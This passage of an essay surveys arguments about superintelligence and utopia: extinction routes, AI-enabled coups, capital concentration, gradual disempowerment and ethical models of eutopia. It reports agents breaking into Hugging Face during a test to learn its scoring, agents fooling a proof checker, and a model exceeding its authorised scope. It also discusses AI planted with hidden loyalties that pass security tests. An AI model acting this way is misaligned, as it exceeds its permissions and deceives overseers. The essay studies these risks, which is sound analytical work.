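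William MacAskill, who expects AI to compress a century of progress into a decade, has also criticised the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a race to superintelligence ends well only if a series of things go right, and that it seems hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that they all will, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that he was not nearly so optimistic. He expects people to spoil the future even if alignment goes well.

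### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI agents have started to do things nobody authorised, sometimes with real victims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

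The attack resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, because agents with a narrow goal found that other people's computers were useful for it. It does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or wished anyone harm. They were also working on a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what the task required. But far more capable agents that pursued their tasks just as narrowly could do much more damage without any malice.

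In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Pessimists can point out that even one of the world's best-funded laboratories did not get the behaviour it wanted, while optimists can answer that OpenAI found the fault in testing and shelved the model because of it. Both are right about this model, but a far more capable one might recognise the tests, behave well until they ended, and so pass them.

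Developers have generally said that their released models pose a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. They know these models better than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial interest in rating the risk as low. The ratings rest partly on what models cannot do, such as carry out a long plan unnoticed. This reason for a low rating will stop applying as models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

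The most hopeful evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems did alignment research and reduced the failures of other models. If this continues, the abilities that make AI dangerous could also make it easier to align, and alignment research might keep pace with an intelligence explosion. But automated researchers need a score to optimize. They can reduce only the failures that a test counts, or learn to fool the test, as some of the agents in the simulated mathematics conference fooled the proof checker. People would have to find out whether either had happened while the systems they were checking became smarter than they are.

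### How everyone could die

If the second premise is false, the worst result is extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five routes to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all human beings, and illustrates each with a story. It sorts the routes by who, if anyone, intends to kill.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
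|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
| States | Governments give fleets of drones fixed rules for retaliation. Each attack triggers a larger one until the war kills almost everyone. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a deadly pathogen and tries to bargain with its private vaccine. |
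| Individuals | A small group of people who want humanity to end rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds until the plan works. |
| An AI system | An AI that runs social media content steals the code of a more general AI. Together they seize the internet, win a war and later kill the survivors. |

The five routes cover every case, since either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. Critch and Tsimerman count each story under the first heading that fits. This is no evidence that any of the routes is likely. Each story is a long series of events, and preventing one of them might be enough to save everyone. Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and give no probabilities.

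Only the last route requires an AI that itself intends to kill. In the war between states, the drones follow rules that human leaders gave them, and in the attack by individuals, the AI assists its users. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of making every machine obey its owner would therefore not rule out several of the routes. The unintended route can happen without anyone seizing power, because people gradually lose their influence as machines take over their work.

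In the story about the AI system, the new rulers at first give the survivors pleasant and entertaining lives to avoid further conflict, then kill them once robots can run the economy alone. People who stayed alive because they were useful, or troublesome to fight, would be safe only until that changed, unless the AI had another reason to spare them.

### The price of sparing people

Some supporters of rapid AI development answer that a superintelligence would have the whole solar system to use and could easily leave the Earth alone. The cost would indeed be tiny. The Earth catches the sunlight that falls on a disc with the Earth's radius, $R$. By the time the light has travelled as far as the Earth, a distance $d$, it has spread over a sphere of radius $d$. With both distances in kilometres, the Earth's share of the Sun's output is

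$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{6{,}371^2}{4 \times 149{,}600{,}000^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A machine that captured all the rest would lose the equivalent of about a seventieth of a second of sunlight a year.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts the figure for Earth's share of the Sun's light, but thinks a superintelligence would not give up even that much without a reason to. He compares it to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $77.18. He would barely notice the loss, yet he does not send that amount to everyone who would like it.

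The disagreement is easier to see if $b$ is the value that the AI puts on people's survival, $c$ is what it loses by leaving them their resources, and $t$ is the loss it expects from the trouble they might cause. It spares them if

$$b > c + t$$

The sunlight calculation shows that $c$ could be extremely small. But if the AI is completely indifferent, $b$ is zero, and any positive $c$ is too much.

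Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. Billionaires also spend money on things that bring no profit. Jeff Bezos, for example, paid to raise old Apollo rocket engines from the sea floor. People care a little about monkeys and old rockets, so these examples suggest that an AI might care a little about people, not that a completely indifferent AI would spare them.

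An AI might let people survive even if it cared about them only slightly. Suppose it valued their survival at one-billionth of what it could gain from all the Sun's light. That would be about twice what it could gain from the light that reaches the Earth, so it would have reason to leave us that light. An AI that learned from human writing might well pick up that much concern, even if its training went badly wrong in other ways. But slight concern could also lead it to preserve something that needs fewer resources than a living Earth, such as a small reserve with a few thousand people or a collection of stored brain scans. People would then have no say in who was preserved or what happened to them afterwards.

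Sunlight may also be the wrong thing to count. A superintelligence would start out on Earth, and leaving all of Earth's mines, power stations and factories to people could delay everything else it wanted to do. People might also build a second superintelligence to compete with it, which could make $t$ much larger than $c$. It could deal with that threat without killing anyone by taking away people's computers, but it would have to think the extra effort worthwhile.

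Trade is another possible reason to spare people. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the book's supplement, mentions it among the hopes that Yudkowsky and Soares address. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one saves time by leaving some tasks to the other. But the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. If a field could either feed one worker or power machines that do a thousand times as much work, its owner would earn more from the machines. Trade also requires both sides to respect property, which a much stronger party need not do.

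### Survival without control

People might also survive a failure of the second premise but never regain control of their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that their lives could still be comfortable. A superintelligence that decided to keep people would have no reason to do it badly, and could look after them as well as possible with the resources it allotted to them. It could even leave them some problems worth solving themselves. But people would have no way to get more resources.

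Even a very small share of the Sun's output could feel generous for a long time. If people kept only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would have about ten thousand times the energy they use now. If their energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, they would need all of it in about 930 years. After that, the population could grow only if each person got less, while the AI used the rest of the Sun's output for its own projects.

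Whether people lived well under such an arrangement would depend on how much the AI cared about them. An AI that cared quite a lot, as in the worlds run by guardian AIs, might cure ageing and prevent wars, but if it cared only enough to leave the Earth its sunlight, people would go on ageing and dying as they do now.

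## Would the benefits reach everyone?

In the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford commented that he thought most of humanity would not take part in a singularity. He reasoned that an equation that goes to infinity no longer does so once it includes a term for resistance, and that in the real world equipment breaks and power supplies fail. A small group might still move ahead until nobody else could follow them, but Benford expected that most people would barely notice and that the group would still need everyone else. Its members would have to protect their supplies from people who envied them, and they could command physical power only by dealing with the rest of humanity.

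If Benford was right about that last point, the rest of humanity could bargain for a share. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, employers workers, and governments taxpayers. Machines that did whatever their controllers wanted could take over all of these roles. Even if alignment succeeded in that narrow sense and AI did not seize power for its own ends, the third premise requires that the benefits reach nearly everyone. That would depend on what the controllers did once they no longer needed anyone's help.

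### Seizing power with obedient machines

A coup usually needs many helpers, who can refuse to take part. In August 1991, opponents of reform tried to take over the Soviet government and failed within three days, partly because commandos would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a handful of people seize power without such helpers, even in an established democracy.

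A president or a general could start by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Human soldiers can disobey or warn a journalist, but these systems would do neither.

The head of an AI company could secretly reach the same position by training a system to pass every security test but still serve one person when the chance came. An army might buy robots that ran on this system and discover the hidden loyalty only when the robots turned on the government. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a loyalty planted in one system could pass to later ones.

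Even AI without hidden loyalties could help a few people seize power if they alone had access to the best systems. They could use those systems to develop new weapons, cyberattacks, political strategy or propaganda that no opponent could match, and build up their power until a coup became easy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want companies to enforce rules against such uses, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

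A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI completely, since they could not easily use people to keep it in check. A human coup would therefore make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, alignment would seem to be working. So the danger of a human coup grows as engineers get better at making AI obey.

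Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and no army could yet replace all its soldiers with machines. The plan would probably also fail if opponents had AI systems about as good, so its success depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose followers expect that the first country or company to automate AI research will pull steadily further ahead until it can disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons, with little loss to itself.

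A small lead widens in relative terms only if the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two projects both double their abilities every four months and one is three months behind, the leader stays about 68 per cent ahead for as long as the doubling continues. In the equation that Sandberg used for the growth of knowledge, the growth rate rises when $\phi$ is above 1. With $\phi$ at 2, a three-month lead puts the leader 12.5 per cent ahead when it is two years from the date at which the equation reaches infinity. A month before that date, the leader has four times its rival's abilities. The dominance doctrine therefore holds only if the strong form of the intelligence explosion occurs, or if military power is so sensitive to ability that a 68 per cent lead is enough.

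A country that won such a race might not share the benefits even with its own citizens. Amadori and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the winning state would remain internally stable, and the tools that defeated its rivals would work equally well for a coup at home.

### Who would own the machines

The benefits could also go to a few people without anyone breaking the law. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their investments. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all work.

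They explain Piketty's mistake with hammers. People can use only so many hammers at once, so each extra one is worth less, while hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. When the rich accumulated capital (everything productive other than labour), they therefore drove down the return on it and drove up wages. A standard equation from economics makes the point exact:

$$\frac{\text{income from capital}}{\text{income from labour}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

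Here $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ is the amount of labour, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other. A negative $\rho$ describes hammers and hands. A positive $\rho$ describes robots that need no hands. Suppose that capital starts with 30 per cent of all income and that owners accumulate more of it, while technology and the number of workers stay the same:

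| Capital per worker | Capital's share if $\rho = -1$ | Capital's share if $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 30% | 30% |
| 10 times as much | 4% | 58% |
| 100 times as much | 0.4% | 81% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.04% | 93% |

In reality technology has changed. Most inventions save labour, so each worker can use more equipment, and capital's share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies that supports the view that $\rho$ has been low, at least in the United States. Capital's share there has recently reached as much as 44 per cent in business outside farming, still far below the nearly 100 per cent they expect under full automation.

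If nearly all income came from capital, it would go to whoever owned the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and many others own little except part of a house, which cannot be used to make computers or robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

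Inequality would keep rising if some people saved more than others. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, and two families start equally rich, but one reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year, so after fifty years the first family is 33 times as rich as the second. Today a poor family can close some of the gap by working, and a poor country can grow quickly by giving its workers better equipment. Trammell and Patel expect both kinds of catching up to end when labour stops being scarce.

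Their remedy is a steep worldwide tax on capital. A single country would struggle to impose one because robot factories could go anywhere, including places without skilled workers. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes, that country's stock of capital will be twice the other's in around a decade at a 5 per cent return, and in one year at a 100 per cent return. At such high returns, a tax haven might soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

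#### Would people still have work to sell?

Trammell and Patel call an economy fully automated when every product has a machine-made version close enough to the human-made one that buyers do not shift their spending to the human-made one, even if some people still work. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that this will happen. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he cites farming, which once employed a huge share of people, who then found other valuable work. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* suggests that people might keep making writing and podcasts that give a community something in common, though Thompson concedes that this might be wishful thinking. Such work is also his own business, and it might employ few people because one writer can serve a million readers as easily as a thousand.

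The disagreement matters a lot for wages. If buyers spent just 1 per cent of their money on human work in an economy a thousand times the size of today's, workers would together earn about 17 times what they earn now, even though labour's share of income had fallen from about 60 per cent to 1 per cent. If buyers did not care who did the work, no worker could charge more than a machine would cost to do the same job. MacAskill and Moorhouse's $100,000 robot, which works as many hours as five people, would cost about $45,000 a year including repairs and power if it lasted five years. If the robot worked as well as a person, a worker would have to accept about $9,000 a year to compete with it.

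In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies to two of the essay's claims, that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is then essentially the only way to limit inequality. He complains that the debate conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value each year, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for older kinds of capital, so an automated economy would have to replace a lot of equipment before it grew at all.

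Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, predicts that AI "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer" (quoted in O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*). Trammell and Patel make a weaker claim, about relative shares, and allow that wages might even be very high. Hinton's prediction would come true only if wages fell faster than prices and governments did little about it.

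TheZvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people debating the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated. Trammell and Patel's forecast depends heavily on the law continuing to protect property. According to Slashdot, Thompson thinks it is contradictory to expect both an AI that can do everything and property laws that never change. He may be right, but his objection gives people without capital little comfort. If the people who controlled the machines could ignore the law, they could ignore a poor person's claim to a share as easily as a rich person's title to a factory.

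### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of their societies even if nobody planned it and no AI system disobeyed. Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to a less visible reason, that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people.

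Thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas help to supply a cup of coffee, mostly because they want to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because she also does work that someone needs. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so companies mostly make what people want. If machines did the work, customers would stop earning wages, and companies would have less reason to make what they wanted.

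Several pressures push companies in that direction. A firm that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments may act faster and better than one that has a manager check every decision. Firms can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, but face few such requirements for machines. Once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer of them learn it, which makes the machines harder to replace.

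People would presumably try to stop this through politics, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each part of society would weaken the others. A company that has replaced its staff has more money to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems could also supply much of the art, advice and companionship that influence people's opinions, so citizens might not agree that anything was wrong. Laws that favoured automation would then make the company richer, giving it even more to spend on lobbying.

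In the milder outcome, people stay rich or grow richer, but they control less and less of what the economy does. Most of its output might go into computing projects that no person wanted or understood. In the harsher outcome, machines bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks richer than ever. Past governments also did terrible things to their people, but those that let too many starve eventually collapsed because they depended on human beings. A fully automated state might not need people, so it could let them starve without collapsing.

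States that live on oil offer a rough test of what happens when a government no longer depends on taxpayers. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but much of its population stayed poor under a president who had ruled since 1979. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it shared the money widely. This suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so survival would probably be harder after full automation.

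#### Objections to the gradual story

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems loyal is not enough to protect people, even if everyone had a brilliant adviser to warn them in time. An honest adviser might tell a manager that dropping human oversight would be bad for society, but that her firm will go bankrupt if it is the only one still paying for oversight. Her competitors would hear the same advice, and by following it they could all end up with a result that none of them wanted. But people would not necessarily lose, because loyal advisers might also help the managers negotiate a common rule.

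*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, like a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assumes that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their place. This assumption may be wrong, because building AI takes enormous factories, a steady supply of power and investors who expect to find customers. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, bans or a financial crisis that disrupted all three. An interruption would give people another chance to keep control, though it might also do a lot of harm.

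Trammell and Patel also doubt that people would have to lose their political power along with their jobs. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that technology may spread the ability to destroy more widely. They also compare political power to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now get by going to the gym. A society could similarly choose to build popular power into its institutions.

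In a comment beneath the essay, a contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* finds this unconvincing because biological weapons mostly threaten people, so they would give citizens less and less leverage over a state that ran on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have good reason to reduce or confine a population that could make it. The commenter also thinks that the state will use surveillance to spot rebellions before they start. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about violence, but it does not rule out the peaceful part of Trammell and Patel's proposal, which is to spread ownership and legal power while people still have both.

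### Competition against what people value

Competition could eventually favour beings that have no use for the things people enjoy. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might happen in a world where people can copy their minds into computers. Bostrom uses them to challenge the belief that evolution, having produced human beings, will go on to produce something better. He does not claim that either scenario is likely.

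In his first story, uploaded people find it cheaper to hire specialist programs than to do their own thinking. They buy arithmetic from one program and language from another, and finally pay an "executive" program to make their personal decisions. Those who insist on thinking for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result may be a rich and complicated society with no conscious beings left to enjoy the wealth. In the second story, the workers are still conscious, but only those who never stop working survive, and friendship, jokes and music disappear because they take up time.

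People enjoy activities such as dance and poetry partly because they once helped our ancestors survive and find mates. Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will continue to help. A dance or a poem can advertise the performer's health or intelligence, but an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources. Copied minds would also have no need to attract a mate.

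He argues that only a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival, could permanently control this process. A country that taxed joyless workers and subsidised happy ones would grow more slowly than a country that did neither. A singleton could do this without falling behind, because it would have no competitors. It might be a democratic world government, an alliance or a dictatorship, so it could protect what people value or amount to the most extreme form of the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

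The strength of this competition depends on how much output the valued things take up. Suppose that a power which reinvests everything grows by 30 per cent a year, and that growth falls in proportion to the share of output used for other things. A rival that devotes half its output to leisure grows by 15 per cent, and after fifty years the first power is about 460 times as large. A rival that devotes only 1 per cent grows by 29.7 per cent, and the first power is then 12 per cent larger after the same period. A society that lived mainly for pleasure would therefore quickly fall far behind, but a modestly generous one would take many centuries to fall as far.

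This also bears on whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after human-level AI, a question Trammell discusses in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?* A dictatorship that spent almost nothing on its people would have an advantage, but a small one if people were cheap to support.

### One per cent of a much larger economy

People who expect everyone to benefit usually answer these worries with arithmetic. If the economy grew to a thousand times its present size, 1 per cent of it would be ten times as large as the whole world economy today. Average world output is now about $14,000 per person, so with the same population, that 1 per cent would give everyone about $140,000 a year, even if the owners kept the other 99 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly claims that an intelligence explosion could provide enough for everyone to live in a way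 that today's billionaires would envy.

The arithmetic is correct, and it fully answers one version of the worry, that extreme inequality would by itself make people poor. The owners would not need to be unusually generous. Rich countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income as foreign aid in 2024, and the same fraction of the larger economy would be more than three times today's world output.

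However, if machines outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, $140,000 might pay for endless entertainment and medicine but not for a house. The transfer might also arrive late. An economy that grows by 30 per cent a year takes 26 years to become a thousand times larger, and people who lose their jobs in the first year would need support long before then. O'Neill and colleagues object to the growth itself, because they expect it to be catastrophic for the environment. They would cap resource use and treat AI as common property, which would mean dividing a much smaller economy more evenly.

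Bostrom points out that no society could sustain a guaranteed income if uploaded minds could claim it and reproduce without limit. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, they would outnumber today's human population after 33 weeks. Ten weeks later, the same transfer would give each claimant less than 1 per cent of today's average income. Generous payments would therefore require limits on who could claim them or on how fast minds could copy themselves.

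The calculation also leaves out who decides on the transfer. Foreign aid shows what can happen when the people who receive money have no vote on it. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and as a group they have never reached it. The cost to the giver was never the main issue. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency within months, although the money was a tiny part of the federal budget.

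A transfer that someone can withdraw will probably end at some point. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that a ruler or a company's owners would stop the payments, and nobody ever restored them, the payments would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. People who depended on them would also have to be careful about criticising whoever paid. This is why Trammell and Patel prefer to redistribute capital. Someone who owns part of the capital has a legal claim to its output and does not have to ask for it, although this protects them only if the courts enforce the claim.

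*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Suppose three rivals have equal chances of winning control of everything. Each should prefer a guaranteed third to a one-in-three chance of the whole, because a third would already provide nearly anything a person could want. Once one of them has won, the winner has much less reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest spreading data centres and chip factories across democratic countries now, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

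### Measures taken in 2026

Governments and companies have started to put some controls on the most advanced AI, but most of these controls are weak. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Signing was voluntary, and no court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

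An independent auditor could help find a secret loyalty, provided it could inspect how the company trained its systems. The accord protects much less against the other routes to a coup. The president and the heads of AI companies signed it, and they are among the people best placed to misuse such systems. It gives neither Congress nor the courts a way to stop them. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The appointment gives another part of the oversight to an official who answers to the president.

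New York has gone further and passed a binding law, the RAISE Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November (WXXI News, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*). The act mainly covers safety plans and the reporting of dangerous incidents. The European Union, by contrast, has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

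Some safety measures may even concentrate power. In September OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Releasing these abilities to everyone would have made them available to criminals, but restricting them gives a few people abilities that nobody else has, which is what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Their proposal to share such systems with several independent bodies would avoid both extremes, though each additional body is another place someone could steal them from. OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment to accept outside evaluators, which would at least let more people see what the company is doing.

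None of these measures gives the public a share of the income from AI. A global tax on capital would need the United States and China to agree, and their cooperation on AI has only just begun. After a summit in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

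## Would a safe and abundant world be a good one?

The fourth premise of the argument for utopia is that if superintelligence is safe, ends disease and poverty, and everyone gets a fair share of the results, life will be good and stay good. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes such a world and calls it "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or wherever else they like, and all of them are very happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animals or digital minds (minds that run on computers) suffer.

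Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this world would be far better than ours. They argue that it could still fall far short of what humanity might have achieved, perhaps because of one moral error that nobody there had noticed.

To measure the shortfall, they use a scale on which extinction counts as 0 and a future better than 99.99 per cent of those that might happen counts as 1. They set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 1 and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They call any future worth more than 0.9 a eutopia. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, they admit that their intuition strongly favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia over the gamble with a 90 per cent chance of extinction, which would make that utopia worth more than 0.1, but they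 conclude that the intuition is wrong.

### How one error could cost so much

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often not even the victims saw that these were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same is true today, and that almost every moral outlook agrees, though they differ on what the wrongs are. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions each year. People who care about animals point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms. If even one such complaint is right, a society can be rich, free and mostly content during a moral disaster.

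Even with abundant wealth, people after a singularity would have to decide how large the population should be and what to do with the rest of space. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a vast population of fairly happy people may be best, and a small population of very happy people would waste nearly all the wellbeing that was possible. Critical-level views count only wellbeing above some threshold, so they can reverse that ranking. Some environmentalists might think that most of space should stay a nature reserve forever, while other people would see a reserve as a waste of all the lives it could have supported.

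Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each between 0 and 1,

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times x_3 \times x_4 \times x_5$$

A world that scores 0.5 on each of the five factors then has a value of $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent. One low score can also make the product small even when the other scores are high. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, gives an example in which six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If five factors were independent and each was equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, about half of all worlds would be worth less than 1 per cent.

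Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going perfectly except for chronic pain or severe depression. Such a person's wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of the best lives. The comparison supports a large loss, but not one as extreme as a score of 0.03, which would mean the illness had destroyed almost everything good in the person's life.

The model also assumes that the factors vary independently. A society wise enough to get its population right would probably also treat digital minds well. If all five factors always had the same score as one another, the average value would be about 17 per cent instead of 3 per cent, even though each factor's average would be unchanged. Moorhouse makes this general point in a comment on the summary.

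Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-term effects of AI, raised a different problem. If value depends on very many factors, people who correct one will still get most of the others wrong. MacAskill replied that this would be true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five. With a hundred factors at half their best, correcting one still leaves almost no value. With five, correcting four brings the value to 50 per cent of its maximum.

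*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, although a civilisation that spread suffering across the universe could easily be worse than nothing. Moorhouse answered a similar criticism in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, saying that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely. Their model therefore describes how good a good future would be, and it probably makes the whole range of futures look better than it is.

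### Which ethical views make utopia easy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call an ethical view "easygoing" if it counts many different futures as nearly ideal, and "fussy" if it counts very few. They find that most views are fussy, and that much depends on whether there is a limit to how much good there can be.

| View of value | What a future needs to be worth more than half the best | Is utopia easy? |
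|---|---|---|
| No limit, so twice the resources can do twice the good | Nearly all the galaxies within reach, put to almost the best possible use | No |
| A limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity's part of the universe is too small to approach the limit | No |
| A low limit on humanity's contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Almost no suffering anywhere | No |
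| A low limit on humanity's contribution, with bad subtracted from good first | Plenty of good left over after the subtraction | Yes |

On the first view, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because people could reach about 20 billion galaxies. Using them all would not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of matter and energy would probably create far more value than almost all others, just as a few books sell far more copies than the rest.

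The third view is fussy for a less obvious reason. Let $g$ be the amount of good in the future and $b$ the amount of bad, and let $f$ be a function that rises towards a limit of 1. The third and fourth views are then

$$V = f(g) - f(b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V = f(g - b)$$

Suppose one solar system of happy people is enough to bring $f$ above one half. Then one solar system of equally intense misery subtracts more than one half, however many happy galaxies there are. About $10^{22}$ stars are within reach, so misery in one part in $10^{22}$ of the future would be enough to spoil it, as *No Easy Eutopia* points out.

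The fourth view is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of joy exactly cancel a million galaxies of misery, the future is worth no more than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would turn it into something close to utopia. A reader called OscarD suggested avoiding this jump by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this would work and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed something similar. But he objected that the view would probably still favour early extinction, since it limits how good the future can be but not how bad.

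Someone unsure which view is right might average the values they assign. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on two others, and all three are equally plausible, the average is about 0.53. This method treats the best future as equally important on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is absurd. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had believed, they would have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight under this method.

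The analysis covers only ethical views that can rank every possible future. Forethought admits that this is a very substantive assumption, and many people's ethics don't fit it. Someone who thinks empty galaxies harm nobody, because the people who might have lived there never exist, could find common-sense utopia as good as anyone needs. So the claim that utopia is hard to achieve depends heavily on the idea that creating happy lives is good in itself.

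### Whether people would agree or compromise

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines whether people might reach a eutopia by aiming at it, just as engineers found the very few arrangements of metal that can fly by looking for them. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. The essay's arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

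People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but perhaps only because they help with almost any goal. When everyone has enough of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people engaged in moral reflection to two walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

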